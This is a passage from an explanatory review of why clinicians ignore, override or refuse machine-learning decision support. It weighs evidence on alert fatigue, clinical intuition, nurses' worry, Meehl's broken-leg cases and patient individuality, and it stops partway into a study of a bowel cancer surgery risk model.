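# Why clinicians resist machine-learning decision support: intuition, patient individuality and the right to refuse

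## Clinical prediction models and how clinicians respond to them

Clinical decision support is software that gives a doctor, nurse or other clinician a prediction, an alert or a recommendation about a particular patient. Hospitals have used it for decades. At first it mostly followed fixed rules, such as showing a warning when a doctor orders penicillin for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy. Newer products use a model, a function fitted by computer to past patients' records, to turn a new patient's data into an output. Clinicians now see these outputs when they look for patients who are about to deteriorate, make a diagnosis or choose a treatment.

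Many clinicians use prediction models but reject deference, which means acting on a model's output because the model produced it, even against one's own judgement. They argue that they notice things the model cannot detect, that their patient differs from the average patient in the data, and that they must answer for the result. Their opponents reply that a good model is more accurate on average than a clinician, and that patients do worse when clinicians disregard its output.

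### From patient data to an alert

Hospitals use early warning scores to find ward patients at risk of needing intensive care or dying in the next 12 to 48 hours. *Engaging Hospital Staff to Identify Levers for Adoption of Clinical Decision Support* (Sperber, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) describes two such scores at two hospitals in Duke University's health system in North Carolina. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) adds up points for seven measurements, mainly vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure, and a nurse can see how many points each one contributed. Duke's own score comes from a machine-learning model trained on the hospital's records, with more than 40 inputs, and nobody can tell from the score how much any single input mattered. Charge nurses see only a risk level, shown as red, yellow or green.

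Other models produce a diagnosis or a treatment recommendation. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed a nurse practitioner who had seen a program find a small bleed inside the skull that the radiologist had missed. They also describe a model, under trial at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, that identifies infected patients who may be more likely to survive with one kind of intravenous fluid than with another, and software that then prompts the clinician to change the order. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* lists several ways to deliver a model's output to clinicians: pop-up windows that block the screen until someone responds, scores on a dashboard, ranked worklists, links to a ready-made set of orders, and messages to a team.

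A risk score triggers an alert when it crosses a threshold that people choose. An invented example shows why the choice matters. Of 1,000 ward patients, 50 will deteriorate, and the hospital can set the alert to go off at a predicted risk of 20% or 10%.

| | Alert at 20% or more | Alert at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorating patients who trigger an alert | 30 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 90% |
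| Other patients who trigger an alert | 95 of 950 | 190 of 950 |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 20% |
| Total alerts | 125 | 235 |
| Positive predictive value | 24% | 19% |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome for whom the alert goes off. The false-positive rate is the share of patients without the outcome for whom it goes off. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, which is the measure nurses experience directly on the ward. At the lower threshold, the false-positive rate is only 20%, but about four in five alerts are for patients who were not going to deteriorate, because these patients greatly outnumber those who were. Duke's developers set the boundaries between their colours by weighing sensitivity against positive predictive value.

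Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. Suppose the model assigns a risk of 20% to 50 of the thousand patients. If about 10 of them deteriorate, the model is well calibrated at that level. If only 5 do, it overstates the risk twofold, and a threshold of 20% in effect flags patients whose real risk is 10%. A model can rank patients correctly and still give them the wrong probabilities, which matters a good deal when a clinician has to weigh the predicted risk against the harm of a treatment.

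### What makes a decision complex

Some clinical decisions are almost as simple as looking up an answer in a table. Others are complex because several problems interact, treating one can worsen another, the facts change by the hour, and the right choice depends partly on what the patient wants.

Intensive care is the standard example of treatment in which each choice alters the conditions for the next. Darla and colleagues gave five clinicians the case of a 54-year-old man with several chronic illnesses and septic shock. In septic shock, the body's response to an infection damages its organs, and blood pressure falls dangerously. The team has to choose the first fluids and antibiotics, then decide how much more fluid to give, which drug to use to raise his blood pressure, and whether to add steroids. Fluid that supports the circulation, for example, can also overload the lungs.

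In cancer care, complex decisions involve more people and extend over a longer time. Ercia, Yip and colleagues (2026), in *What are the views of cancer care administrators and clinicians in England*, asked 18 people about a model that uses blood chemistry to predict liver or kidney deterioration during chemotherapy. A specialist doctor prescribes the treatment and obtains consent, a pharmacist checks the prescription against blood results, side effects and dose, and nurses assess whether the patient is fit for the next cycle. Protocol requires blood tests before every cycle, and one doctor would still expect another test even if the trend made kidney failure unlikely. Participants liked the idea of knowing early who was at risk, but they doubted whether the model could detect behaviour that affects a patient's risk, and some feared that fewer tests would mean less contact with patients. These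 views are expectations, since none of the participants had used the tool in practice.

### Four responses

People often lump together four things that clinicians do when they "resist" a model.

The simplest response is not to use a tool at all. For *Perceptions and knowledge of machine learning for paediatric related decision support* (2026), Leonard, Lyttle and colleagues surveyed one lead clinician at each of 65 emergency departments in the United Kingdom and Ireland in 2024. Of these clinicians, 57 were willing to use machine-learning decision support, but only 7 reported using any.

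Ignoring an alert is different, since the tool is there and the output arrives. Frontline nurses at Duke ignored the NEWS alert 86% of the time. They told researchers that they neither understood how the score worked nor knew what to do with it, and that alerts they had not accepted kept firing for the same patient. (NEWS is a points score, so this is no verdict on machine learning.)

An override here means a decision that a clinician makes contrary to a model's output after considering it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examines an alert for high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. The alert fired 1,243 times, and users overrode it in 742 cases (59.6%). The reasons they chose most often were that they would repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient. In free-text comments, some wrote that the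 patient could not tolerate the recommended drug. Most of the listed reasons are decisions to find out more first, and few amount to rejecting the advice.

Finally, a clinician may refuse an employer's or a protocol's instruction to follow the model. The clinician is then objecting to that authority as much as to the software. Laws that protect overrides apply mainly to this kind of refusal.

Published figures rarely separate ignored alerts from overridden ones, because the software usually records only a click. Sperber and colleagues cite research in which clinicians ignored or overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of prescribing alerts and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Expert reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate.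 That share was high for allergy warnings (63.4% to 100%), often because the patient had taken the drug before without trouble, and ranged from 0% to 95% for warnings about drug interactions. Override rates also vary by specialty. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that clinicians overrode 37% of 2,361 gene-based alerts about painkillers, from 4% in emergency medicine to 57% in rheumatology.

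These are mostly rule-based prescribing alerts, so the numbers can't be assumed to hold for machine-learning predictions, but they do show that a high override rate is weak evidence of bad care. An override can reflect a duplicate message, a known exception, bad timing or a justified decision (*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*).

### Resistance to deference

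Clinicians choose to use AI, which suggests that they don't object to it as such. The American Medical Association (AMA), a professional body for US doctors, surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. Its press release, *AI Usage Among Doctors Doubles as Confidence in Technology Grows* (2026), reports that 81% used AI, up from 38% in 2023. The full results, in *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), show that the 81% includes 9% of respondents who were unsure which tools their practice offered, while 72% used at least one. The most common use was summaries of research and standards of care (39%), and only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis.

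In the AMA results, 76% of physicians saw an advantage in AI for patient care, up from 65% in 2023, while 40% were equally excited and concerned. About 88% had at least a mild concern that clinicians would lose skills, with 70% seriously concerned about students and residents and 28% about themselves. Patient privacy was the only area in which more physicians expected AI to harm than to help. Physicians ranked clear rules on liability first among the regulatory steps that would make them trust and adopt AI, and 85% wanted to be consulted about adoption or responsible for it. These are self-reports, but physicians seem to want control over AI more than they oppose it.

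Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports on 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who used OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers clinical questions. They sent it 270 million queries between January 2024 and June 2026. About 52% concerned clinical decisions, mostly treatment, and the questions often fell outside the clinician's own specialty. Clinicians decide when to ask such a service a question and what to do with the answer, whereas a risk alert arrives without their asking for it.

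To study how trust in AI changes with the stakes, Darla and colleagues surveyed 57 clinicians, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments, and interviewed 11 for the Emory study, published in October 2026. Of the survey respondents, 75% would trust AI recommendations for stable ward patients, 47% for deteriorating ward patients, 44% for critically ill patients in intensive care, and 44% for emergency patients without a diagnosis. With so few respondents, the last three figures are statistically indistinguishable, but trust was lower for all three groups than for stable patients. Strong distrust rose from 2% for stable patients to 12% for those in intensive care.

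In the interviews, clinicians described a tool they could check and set aside. One nurse said, "I only trust AI 50%," and reported still going through the reasoning. An emergency physician called the attitude "trust, but verify". In the survey, 79% agreed that overreliance on AI endangers patients. An intensive care physician called this danger automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite having evidence that should have led one to reject it. Ten of the 11 interviewees preferred an alert that required their approval to one that changed the order automatically. Darla and colleagues warn that what clinicians prefer may not work best, since earlier research suggests that people comply less with optional alerts.

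The study has serious limits. It covers one health system, and the participants were volunteers responding to mock alerts and hypothetical patients. Most had never used AI in their clinical work. Several of the researchers also work on the trial that supplied the mock alerts. One result complicates the main finding. The five clinicians who worked through the septic shock case were sceptical of AI for the routine first steps but more open to it for the harder later ones, provided they trusted the data. Five people are too few to prove much, but the case suggests that severity of illness and difficulty of the decision may have different effects on trust. Clinicians may see no use for a model when they can follow a protocol, but welcome help with decisions that have no settled answer.

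### Practical causes of non-use

A useful test of an objection to a prediction model is whether it would still apply if the model were accurate and its alerts few and well timed. Much of what is called resistance would disappear under those conditions, but the objection that a clinician must answer for the decision would still apply.

Alert fatigue is the best known of these practical causes. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes it as a shift from deliberate to quick, habitual processing when clinicians receive many alerts, visible in a rising override rate. It cites a study of British hospitals in which nurses with more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those with fewer than 10, though that study relies partly on self-report and cannot establish causation. False alarms reinforce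 the habit, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* notes that clinicians who dismiss alerts automatically also miss the true ones.

Some prediction tools perform so poorly that clinicians can justify ignoring them without appealing to intuition. One example is a widely used sepsis model from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records. According to the commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the model performed much worse on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested the second version at another health system, measuring the probability that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who does not. A result of 0.5 is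 no better than chance, and the model achieved 0.53 when the test included muting repeat alerts for a time, as many hospitals do to spare their staff. This is probably because an early false alarm mutes a later alert that would have been timely. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, hospital clinicians rarely found sepsis alerts accurate or informative.

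Workflow, training and equipment account for much of the rest. After nurses at Duke complained, the developers simplified the risk display and limited alerts to around shift changes. Of the 22 Emory respondents who had used AI, 12 named insufficient training as a barrier and 12 named lack of trust. Among the 52 British and Irish emergency leads whose departments had no machine-learning tools, 36 blamed a shortage of skilled staff, 29 blamed poor or missing electronic data, and four cited lack of trust.

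### The two positions

Beyond the practical complaints, there is a disagreement about authority. One view is that the model is one source of information among several and the decision belongs to the clinician. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of health professionals' views, found this position among nurses and doctors who worked with machine-learning alerts. They welcomed the alerts as a complement, but saw final competence and responsibility as their own and considered their intuition and bedside observations advantages over the software. The other view is that a model that has proved more accurate than clinicians at a task should set the default for that task. A clinician who departs from it would then need a specific reason that would convince a colleague, because overrides without such a reason bring back the errors the model was meant to remove.

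Both sides want decision support, and neither wants clinicians to follow a bad model. They disagree about whether clinicians notice things at the bedside that are missing from the data, and whether a patient's unusual features justify departing from a prediction based on many other patients. They also disagree about whether overriding the model helps patients on balance, whether anyone can tell in time that a patient is unlike those the model was trained on, and how much weight to give the clinician's judgement and the model's prediction when they conflict. The remaining questions are who is responsible when a decision turns out badly, and whether an employer may order a clinician to follow the model.

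## The argument from clinical intuition

Experienced clinicians often say they recognise a very sick patient before they can explain what they have noticed. In *Discovering clinical phronesis*, an interview study of practical wisdom in medicine, a psychiatrist recalled seeing a patient on rounds and having "the instinct of a physician" that she might die at any moment. A surgeon said a gut feeling had led him to depart from his usual way of controlling a bleed, and that the change had worked.

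Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people can use but cannot fully put into words. *AI in medical diagnosis* (Göndöcs and Dörfler, 2024) describes how dermatologists rely on it to diagnose melanoma, a skin cancer. The 17 dermatologists interviewed for the study said that diagnosis involves understanding the whole patient as well as looking for patterns in a mole. One said that a patient's anxiety might influence the final judgement.

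The argument from clinical intuition is that a clinician who senses that something is wrong should act, even if the model gives a low risk. The model works only from what people and machines have entered in the record, while a clinician at the bedside also responds to the colour of a patient's skin, the way she answers a question, or a daughter's remark that her mother is not herself. Clinicians who waited until they could justify their concern in writing, or until the model's risk score rose, would sometimes act too late.

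The argument from clinical intuition involves two separate claims. The information claim is that clinicians have evidence the model lacks. The processing claim is that experienced clinicians draw better conclusions than the model from the same evidence. A hospital could address the information claim by adding more observations to the record, but if the processing claim is true, experienced clinicians would still draw better conclusions than the model from a complete record.

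### What clinicians think a model misses

In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested AICare with 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics in China. AICare predicts the risk of death within a year for patients on long-term dialysis, and the risk of premature birth for women carrying more than one baby. It shows how the risk has changed from visit to visit and which measurements contributed most. Each clinician assessed ten past cases, five with AICare and five from the record alone.

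One resident in kidney medicine made the information claim directly, saying that the system had "observational blind spots", such as subtle changes in a patient's mental state or swelling. Other participants objected to how the system used the data it had. A chief physician distrusted it when it gave priority to cystatin C, a blood marker of kidney function, in a way that contradicted conventional knowledge. A senior nurse suspected that it put too much weight on uric acid. But another doctor, who usually concentrated on albumin and potassium, said that the system "opened up my thinking" by emphasizing sodium and a hormone called PTH, two values in the record that she had not been giving much attention.

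Intensive care clinicians also distinguish between reading data and dealing with people. Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024), in *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, interviewed 61 intensive care doctors and nurses and surveyed 19 data scientists about six core tasks. Both groups wanted to keep AI out of interactions with patients, whatever the technology could do. For monitoring patient data, however, the preferred design was full automation, with people stepping in only when something went wrong. This is some evidence against the processing claim, since clinicians who believed they read streams of measurements better than a machine would presumably want to keep that task. They reserved patient contact for humans because of the relationship with the patient and ethical concerns, which have little to do with accuracy.

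*Building a house without foundations?* (McLennan, Fiske and Celi, 2024) reports the views of 59 intensive care professionals from 24 countries. Most did not mind if nobody could explain how a model reached its output, provided there was good evidence that it was safe and useful. They added that clinical judgement should combine a range of patient information with professional expertise and not rest purely on an algorithm. Some worried that junior staff already spent too much time looking at the screen instead of the patient. In the Emory study, an intensive care physician told Darla and colleagues that his examination skills fell short of his predecessors' and that those of younger colleagues had eroded further. If so, clinicians may have less of the bedside information on which the argument depends, because they can only use signs that they look for and know how to recognise.

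In geriatrics, the decisions that people leave to intuition are mostly about what a patient would want. For *An ethical assessment of professional opinions on concerns, chances, and limitations*, Parchmann, Hansen and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 experts in Germany and Austria about a planned AI dashboard for older surgical patients. The interviewees thought AI should not be used for end-of-life decisions, palliative care or severe dementia, where they considered human factors and intuition indispensable. They argued that only conversation and human contact can reveal the presumed wishes of a patient who can no longer state them. Only five of the 19 were physicians, and the others were lawyers, ethicists and computer scientists, so this is not a survey of clinical opinion. Their argument is still strong, because even a perfect forecast of survival would not show whether a patient would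 have wanted the treatment.

### Gut feeling about sick children

Interviews can show what clinicians believe about their intuition, but to test whether it carries diagnostic information, researchers have to record it before the outcome is known and then compare it with the outcome.

Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012), in *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children*, did this with 3,890 children who saw a general practitioner or community paediatrician in Flanders, Belgium. At the end of each consultation, before any test results, the doctor answered two questions. One asked whether the illness seemed serious from the history, observation and examination (clinical impression). The other asked whether the doctor sensed that something was wrong, even without knowing why (gut feeling). The researchers counted an answer of "unsure" to the second question as a gut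 feeling. They then used hospital records to identify the 21 children who had spent at least 24 hours in hospital with a serious infection such as pneumonia.

The most informative group is the 3,369 children whom doctors judged not to be seriously ill, because in this group gut feeling and clinical assessment could disagree.

| | Gut feeling | No gut feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Later in hospital with a serious infection | 2 | 4 |
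| No serious infection | 44 | 3,319 |

Doctors had a gut feeling about 33% of the children with a serious infection (2 of 6) and 1.3% of the others (44 of 3,363). Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 25.5, so a gut feeling multiplied the odds of serious infection by about 25, a large effect for a single clinical sign. But the risk started so low that it rose only from about 0.2% to 4%. Acting on every gut feeling could have caught two missed cases, with 44 false alarms. The likelihood ratio is also imprecise because there were only six cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 7.9 to 82.

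Parental concern was one of the main triggers of gut feelings. When parents felt that the illness was different from anything their child had had before, the odds that the doctor would report a gut feeling were 36 times as high. Drowsiness, abnormal breathing, weight loss and convulsions also contributed, but temperature made no difference. The researchers had told the doctors beforehand that such feelings might come from the parents' behaviour, which may have strengthened the link. Even so, a parent's remark that their child has never been like this before is evidence that a model working from blood tests and vital signs does not have.

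A larger English study, *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* (Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues, 2018), gave a less favourable result. It followed 8,394 children with a cough and respiratory infection. Clinicians reported a gut feeling that something was wrong in 20% of them, compared with about 3% in Flanders. They were more likely to prescribe antibiotics for these children or refer them to hospital. But after the researchers adjusted for other factors, gut feeling did not predict whether a child would come back sicker or enter hospital within 30 days. Treatment may have prevented some of those outcomes, and the English clinicians probably counted milder feelings than the Flemish doctors did, since they reported them so much more often.

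The clinicians had filled in a detailed form that covered pallor, low energy, laboured breathing and crackles in the lungs, and these features predicted fairly well which children would prompt a gut feeling. Once the analysis adjusted for them, the feeling added nothing detectable. This counts against the claim that clinicians have a special power of judgement, but it supports the claim that their observations are valuable. Someone in the room had to notice that a child was pale, and a routine electronic record may not include this.

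Other evidence on children is sparse and mixed. *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* reports that in feverish children, a gut feeling of serious illness had limited value for predicting serious bacterial infection, especially when it came from trainees, but a doctor's sense of reassurance did predict its absence. A review, *The Role of Parental Concerns in the Recognition of Sepsis in Children*, found one study with original data on how accurately parental concern identifies sepsis, and it used the same Flemish children.

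### Nurses' worry

Intuition already has an official role on hospital wards. Many early warning systems allow a nurse to call for help out of worry, even when other markers do not show deterioration. However, Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025) note in *When Nurses Worry* that it is not always clear what worry means.

Researchers have tried to identify the signs behind clinical intuition. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, a systematic review, identified 37 signs and symptoms and sorted them into ten groups. Nurses frequently described worry before vital signs changed. Most of the evidence was retrospective, though, and people who know that a patient deteriorated may remember more worry than they felt. The nine items in a Dutch score are breathing, circulation, shivering, mental state, agitation, pain, an unexpected course of illness, the patient's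 own feelings and the nurse's subjective observations. *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition*, a commentary on another such scale, notes that a patient with a heart attack may score below 5 on NEWS, the vital-signs score that nurses use at Duke, but have other symptoms that require emergency care.

*The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019) reports a study in which nurses on four wards at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota rated their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of a shift and updated the rating if their worry changed. The study covered 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient during one nursing shift). On an average day, 0.15% of patients went to intensive care. The figure was 2.6% after a rating of 3 or 4 (likelihood ratio 17.8) and 5.8% after a 4 (likelihood ratio 40.4). Reviewers who did not know the ratings examined 492 episodes in which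 nurses had suspected deterioration, and agreed with the nurses in 380 (77%).

The figures are impressive, but the nurses' worry could itself affect the outcome. Nurses almost always called a doctor or other provider when their worry rose to 3 or 4, and those calls could lead to a transfer. The ratings also cannot be used to separate the two claims, because nurses could see the vital signs as well as the patient. Romero-Brufau and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell intuition from conscious analysis. They suggest that pattern recognition explains part of the accuracy, because worry predicted transfers better than most published early warning scores, but a simpler explanation is that the nurses had more information than the scores use.

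### When intuition deserves trust

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had studied expert intuition, Kahneman its errors and Klein its successes among firefighters. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough that present cues indicate what will happen next, and the expert must have learned those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. On this view, intuition means recognizing a new case as similar to earlier ones whose outcomes the expert learned. A person's intuitions can therefore be reliable for one task and unreliable for another within the same job.

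Spotting acute deterioration meets both conditions reasonably well. Patients developing respiratory failure or sepsis often breathe faster, look worse or become confused within hours. A ward nurse watches the same patients throughout a shift and usually finds out soon whether they got worse. Romero-Brufau and colleagues make a similar point, and one of their results fits it. Reviewers confirmed 68% of the suspected deteriorations reported by nurses with less than a year's experience and 79% of those reported by more experienced ones.

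General practice offers weaker feedback, because serious infection is rare and a doctor who sends a child home may never hear what happened next. In the Flemish study, the gut feelings of experienced doctors were no more accurate than those of inexperienced ones. Kahneman and Klein's account would predict this if practice without feedback teaches little, but the study included only 21 serious infections, too few to settle the question.

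Clinicians can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was known for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues with unwashed hands, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. A milder version of this problem occurs on modern wards when a nurse's worry leads to a transfer to intensive care. The transfer seems to confirm the worry, whether or not the patient needed it.

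Predicting survival years ahead meets neither condition well. Later illnesses and changes of treatment make the outcome less predictable, and by the time it is known, the doctor may have forgotten the forecast or lost contact with the patient. The dialysis cases in the AICare study involved a forecast of only one year. Eight kidney clinicians working without the system correctly judged whether the patient's risk was high or low in 25 of 40 assessments (62.5%). The model was right in eight of the ten cases they assessed.

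This comparison tests the processing claim fairly directly, since the clinicians and the model both worked only from the records. The result does not support the claim, but ten cases are too few to refute it, and the researchers deliberately included some that the model got wrong. Much larger comparisons of clinicians with formulas provide stronger evidence on this point.

### Confidence and accuracy

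Critics of intuition object that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, and Kahneman and Klein also agreed on this. People can feel as sure of an intuition based on a few memorable cases as of one based on years of good feedback, so they can't tell which kind they have from how sure they feel.

Zhu and colleagues found that clinicians' confidence and accuracy did not clearly rise together when they used AICare. Average confidence among the 16 clinicians rose from 3.29 to 3.71 on a five-point scale, a statistically significant increase. Accuracy, measured in the eight kidney clinicians, rose from 62.5% to 72.5%, but this increase was not statistically significant. The study was too small to rule out a real gain in accuracy, and the extra confidence came from using a tool, not from intuition alone. Still, the study shows that clinicians can become more confident without good evidence that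 they have become more accurate.

Another reason people trust intuition too much is that clinicians under pressure often have no time for anything else. *Expert decision-making in clinicians*, a study of urgent care, concludes that intuitive decision-making suits people in that setting but does not produce optimal solutions. Intuition can be the best method available to a busy doctor and still be worse than a calculation that a computer performs in a second.

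Gut feelings can still be informative despite this objection. At the Mayo Clinic, patients with the highest worry rating were more likely to go to intensive care than the wider group rated 3 or 4, so the strength of the nurses' worry was informative there. Researchers could establish this because the nurses had written down their ratings before the outcome, and few clinicians have such a record of their own intuitions.

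Intuition is also less useful for dismissing an alarm than for raising one. Four of the six seriously ill children whom the Flemish doctors had misjudged prompted no gut feeling that something was wrong, and the absence of that feeling lowered the risk of serious illness only from 0.2% to 0.1%. A worried clinician therefore has good reason to look again at a patient whom the model rates as low-risk, but a clinician who feels no worry has a weaker case for ignoring a high score, unless something specific reassures them.

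### Recording intuition for the model

People who favour following the model answer the information claim by arguing that clinicians can record their worry and developers can add it to the model's inputs. Simple prediction rules already do this. Van den Bruel and Thompson describe a rule for ruling out serious infection in children based on four features: the clinician's gut feeling, breathlessness, a temperature above 39.5°C, and diarrhoea in a child aged 1 to 2½. Its sensitivity is 97% and its specificity 87%, so about 3% of seriously ill children have none of the four features.

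Hospitals could do something similar. Romero-Brufau and colleagues want nurses' worry included in the electronic record and point out that a worry rating from 0 to 4 is easy to add to an early warning score. *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring* recommends building structured worry scores into patient files and warning criteria, because sensors cannot collect this information. It found that a worry checklist could help identify surgical patients with complications. None of these studies tested whether patients do better when a machine-learning model uses nurses' worry as an input.

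There are some obstacles to using nurses' worry as a model input. Turnbull and colleagues found in England that clinicians differ in how readily they report a gut feeling, so the same answer can mean different things from different people. At the Mayo Clinic, two nurses who rated the same patient chose the same number 70% of the time, although they agreed in 93% of cases on whether the patient was deteriorating. The model's output could also influence the rating. A nurse who sees a low risk score first may record less worry, and the rating would then repeat what the model had already calculated. To keep the rating independent, the nurse would have to record it before seeing the score.

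### Which claim survives

The information claim holds, within limits. Clinicians notice things that are missing from many records, and several of these, including a parent's alarm and a nurse's worry, are associated with serious illness. But the claim applies only to clinicians who have examined the patient or spoken to the family, and it weakens as more of what they observe reaches the model. It is strongest for observations made after the model produced its output and for knowledge of what the patient wants.

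The processing claim has less support. None of these studies shows that clinicians judge better than a model when both have the same evidence, and the English children's study suggests that much of what feels like insight is ordinary observation that nobody had written down. A nurse who says "he was joking with me this morning and now he won't look at me" therefore gives a better reason to depart from a low risk score than a specialist who has read the same blood results the model used and simply feels that it is wrong.

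## The argument from patient individuality

For *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 doctors, including four urologists, about planned software that would help read prostate scans and spare some men a biopsy. A Belgian urologist said that "one patient is not the same as another" and assigned patients' age, other illnesses and psychology to "the human domain". The doctors thought AI would be most useful in the grey zones of diagnosis, but they also trusted it least there.

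The urologist's remark is obviously true, but age and other illnesses are among the first inputs that developers include in a model. The remark is therefore a reason to depart from a model only when combined with at least one of four further claims.

Clinicians may mean several things when they say that a patient is an individual. One is that the model lacks a decisive fact. For example, a man's scan looks suspicious, but he had a biopsy last week and the dark patch is blood. Another is that he belongs to several groups with different risks, such as men with a reassuring blood test and men whose brothers had prostate cancer. A third is that a treatment's effect on him may differ from its average effect. Radiotherapy that prolongs life on average won't prolong the life of a man whose tumour would never have spread. Finally, patients want different things. Of two men with the same tumour and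 forecast, one may want the tumour removed whatever the side effects, while the other would rather live with it than risk incontinence.

### Broken-leg cases

The claim about missing facts is strongest in an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. Nobody sensible would stick with the formula, which has no term for broken legs because they are so rare.

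Broken-leg cases also occur in hospitals. Suppose a patient's vital signs are normal and the model gives him a low risk of deterioration, but a pharmacist has just discovered that he received ten times the intended dose of a drug. The clinician should act at once, however accurate the model has been for other patients.

Meehl returned to the example in a 1957 paper, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, to explain why it is so convincing. People can establish almost without error that a leg is broken. A broken leg nearly always keeps a person at home, whatever else is true of him, and predicting this requires no contested theory of the professor's character. The tenfold overdose comes close to this standard. "He's a fighter" falls far short, because doctors disagree about who is a fighter and nobody has shown that fighters survive more often.

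In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Meehl and two fellow psychologists, Robyn Dawes and David Faust, concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions like the broken leg, and introduce more errors than they correct.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly this happens. A model makes a yes-or-no prediction for each of 100 patients and is right about 80. Five of its 20 errors are genuine broken-leg cases, and a clinician who reverses only those five raises the total to 85. Suppose the clinician also mistakes 19 of the other 95 patients, scattered at random, for broken-leg cases. Sixteen of these reversals make a correct prediction wrong and three happen to fix a wrong one, so the total falls to 72. About seven false exceptions would cancel out the gain from the five genuine ones.

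### The reference class problem

Every patient belongs to many groups, and an outcome may be common in one group and rare in another. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among these groups the reference class problem. The logician John Venn gave a medical example in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. He supposed that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both figures could be true, and a doctor advising an Englishman with tuberculosis would still not know what to recommend.

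A narrower group of earlier patients can resemble the current patient more closely, but it gives a less precise estimate. Suppose a surgeon is considering an operation for a very fit woman of 82. Of 3,000 earlier patients over 80, 360 (12%) died within a year. Only 40 of them were as fit as she is, and two of those (5%) died. With so few patients, the underlying risk could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. If the surgeon also looks for patients with her diabetes and her heart rhythm, the group might shrink to three. With enough detail, there would be no earlier patients left to learn from.

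A model avoids this by estimating from all the patients how much age, fitness and diabetes each contribute to risk, then combining those contributions for her. It can therefore give a figure for a combination that is rare or absent in its data. The figure depends on the assumption that these factors combine in her much as they do in other people, and on which inputs the developers chose. Two models with different inputs can both be well calibrated and still give the same woman different risks, because calibration compares predictions with outcomes in groups of patients.

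A surgeon who says that a patient is not a typical 82-year-old has good reason to object to a score based on age alone. The objection is weaker against a model that already includes the patient's fitness, unless the model was trained on too few similar patients to give a reliable prediction.

### Average effects and individual effects

A clinical trial measures what a treatment does to a group. Suppose 20% of untreated patients and 15% of treated patients die, so treatment prevents five deaths per 100 patients. Very different patterns of benefit and harm could produce the same result.

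| Patients per 100 | If treatment harms nobody | If treatment harms many |
|---|---|---|
| Survive only if treated | 5 | 20 |
| Survive only if untreated | 0 | 15 |
| Die either way | 15 | 0 |
| Survive either way | 80 | 65 |

In both columns, 20 patients die without treatment and 15 die with it. The trial cannot distinguish between the columns, because nobody sees what would have happened to each patient otherwise. A clinician is right that an average benefit does not guarantee a benefit for this patient, but that alone is no reason to withhold the treatment. Even in the second column, more patients gain than lose, so a clinician who can't tell which patients will gain does better by treating.

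Models can help clinicians apply an average treatment effect to individual patients. If a drug reduces everyone's risk of death by a quarter, it saves ten lives per 100 patients whose risk is 40%, but only one per 100 patients whose risk is 4%. A model that predicts risk can help to show who has most to gain, provided that the relative reduction is similar across patients.

Many risk models predict how often an outcome occurs in patients who received a certain kind of care, but do not estimate what a treatment would change. Clinicians can mistake a high risk among treated patients for a reason not to treat.

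### The bleeding patient

A team of cancer specialists nearly made this mistake in a simulation. Bräuner, Bruun and colleagues (2026), in *User perceptions of machine learning models as decision support for colorectal cancer*, ran mock versions of the meetings at which surgeons, oncologists and other specialists agree on treatment. Teams from four hospitals, 28 clinicians in all, discussed 24 past patients. In half of the meetings they could see the output of AID-SURG, a model that predicts the risk of dying within a year of planned bowel cancer surgery and sorts patients into four groups, from A (below 1%) to D (above 15%).

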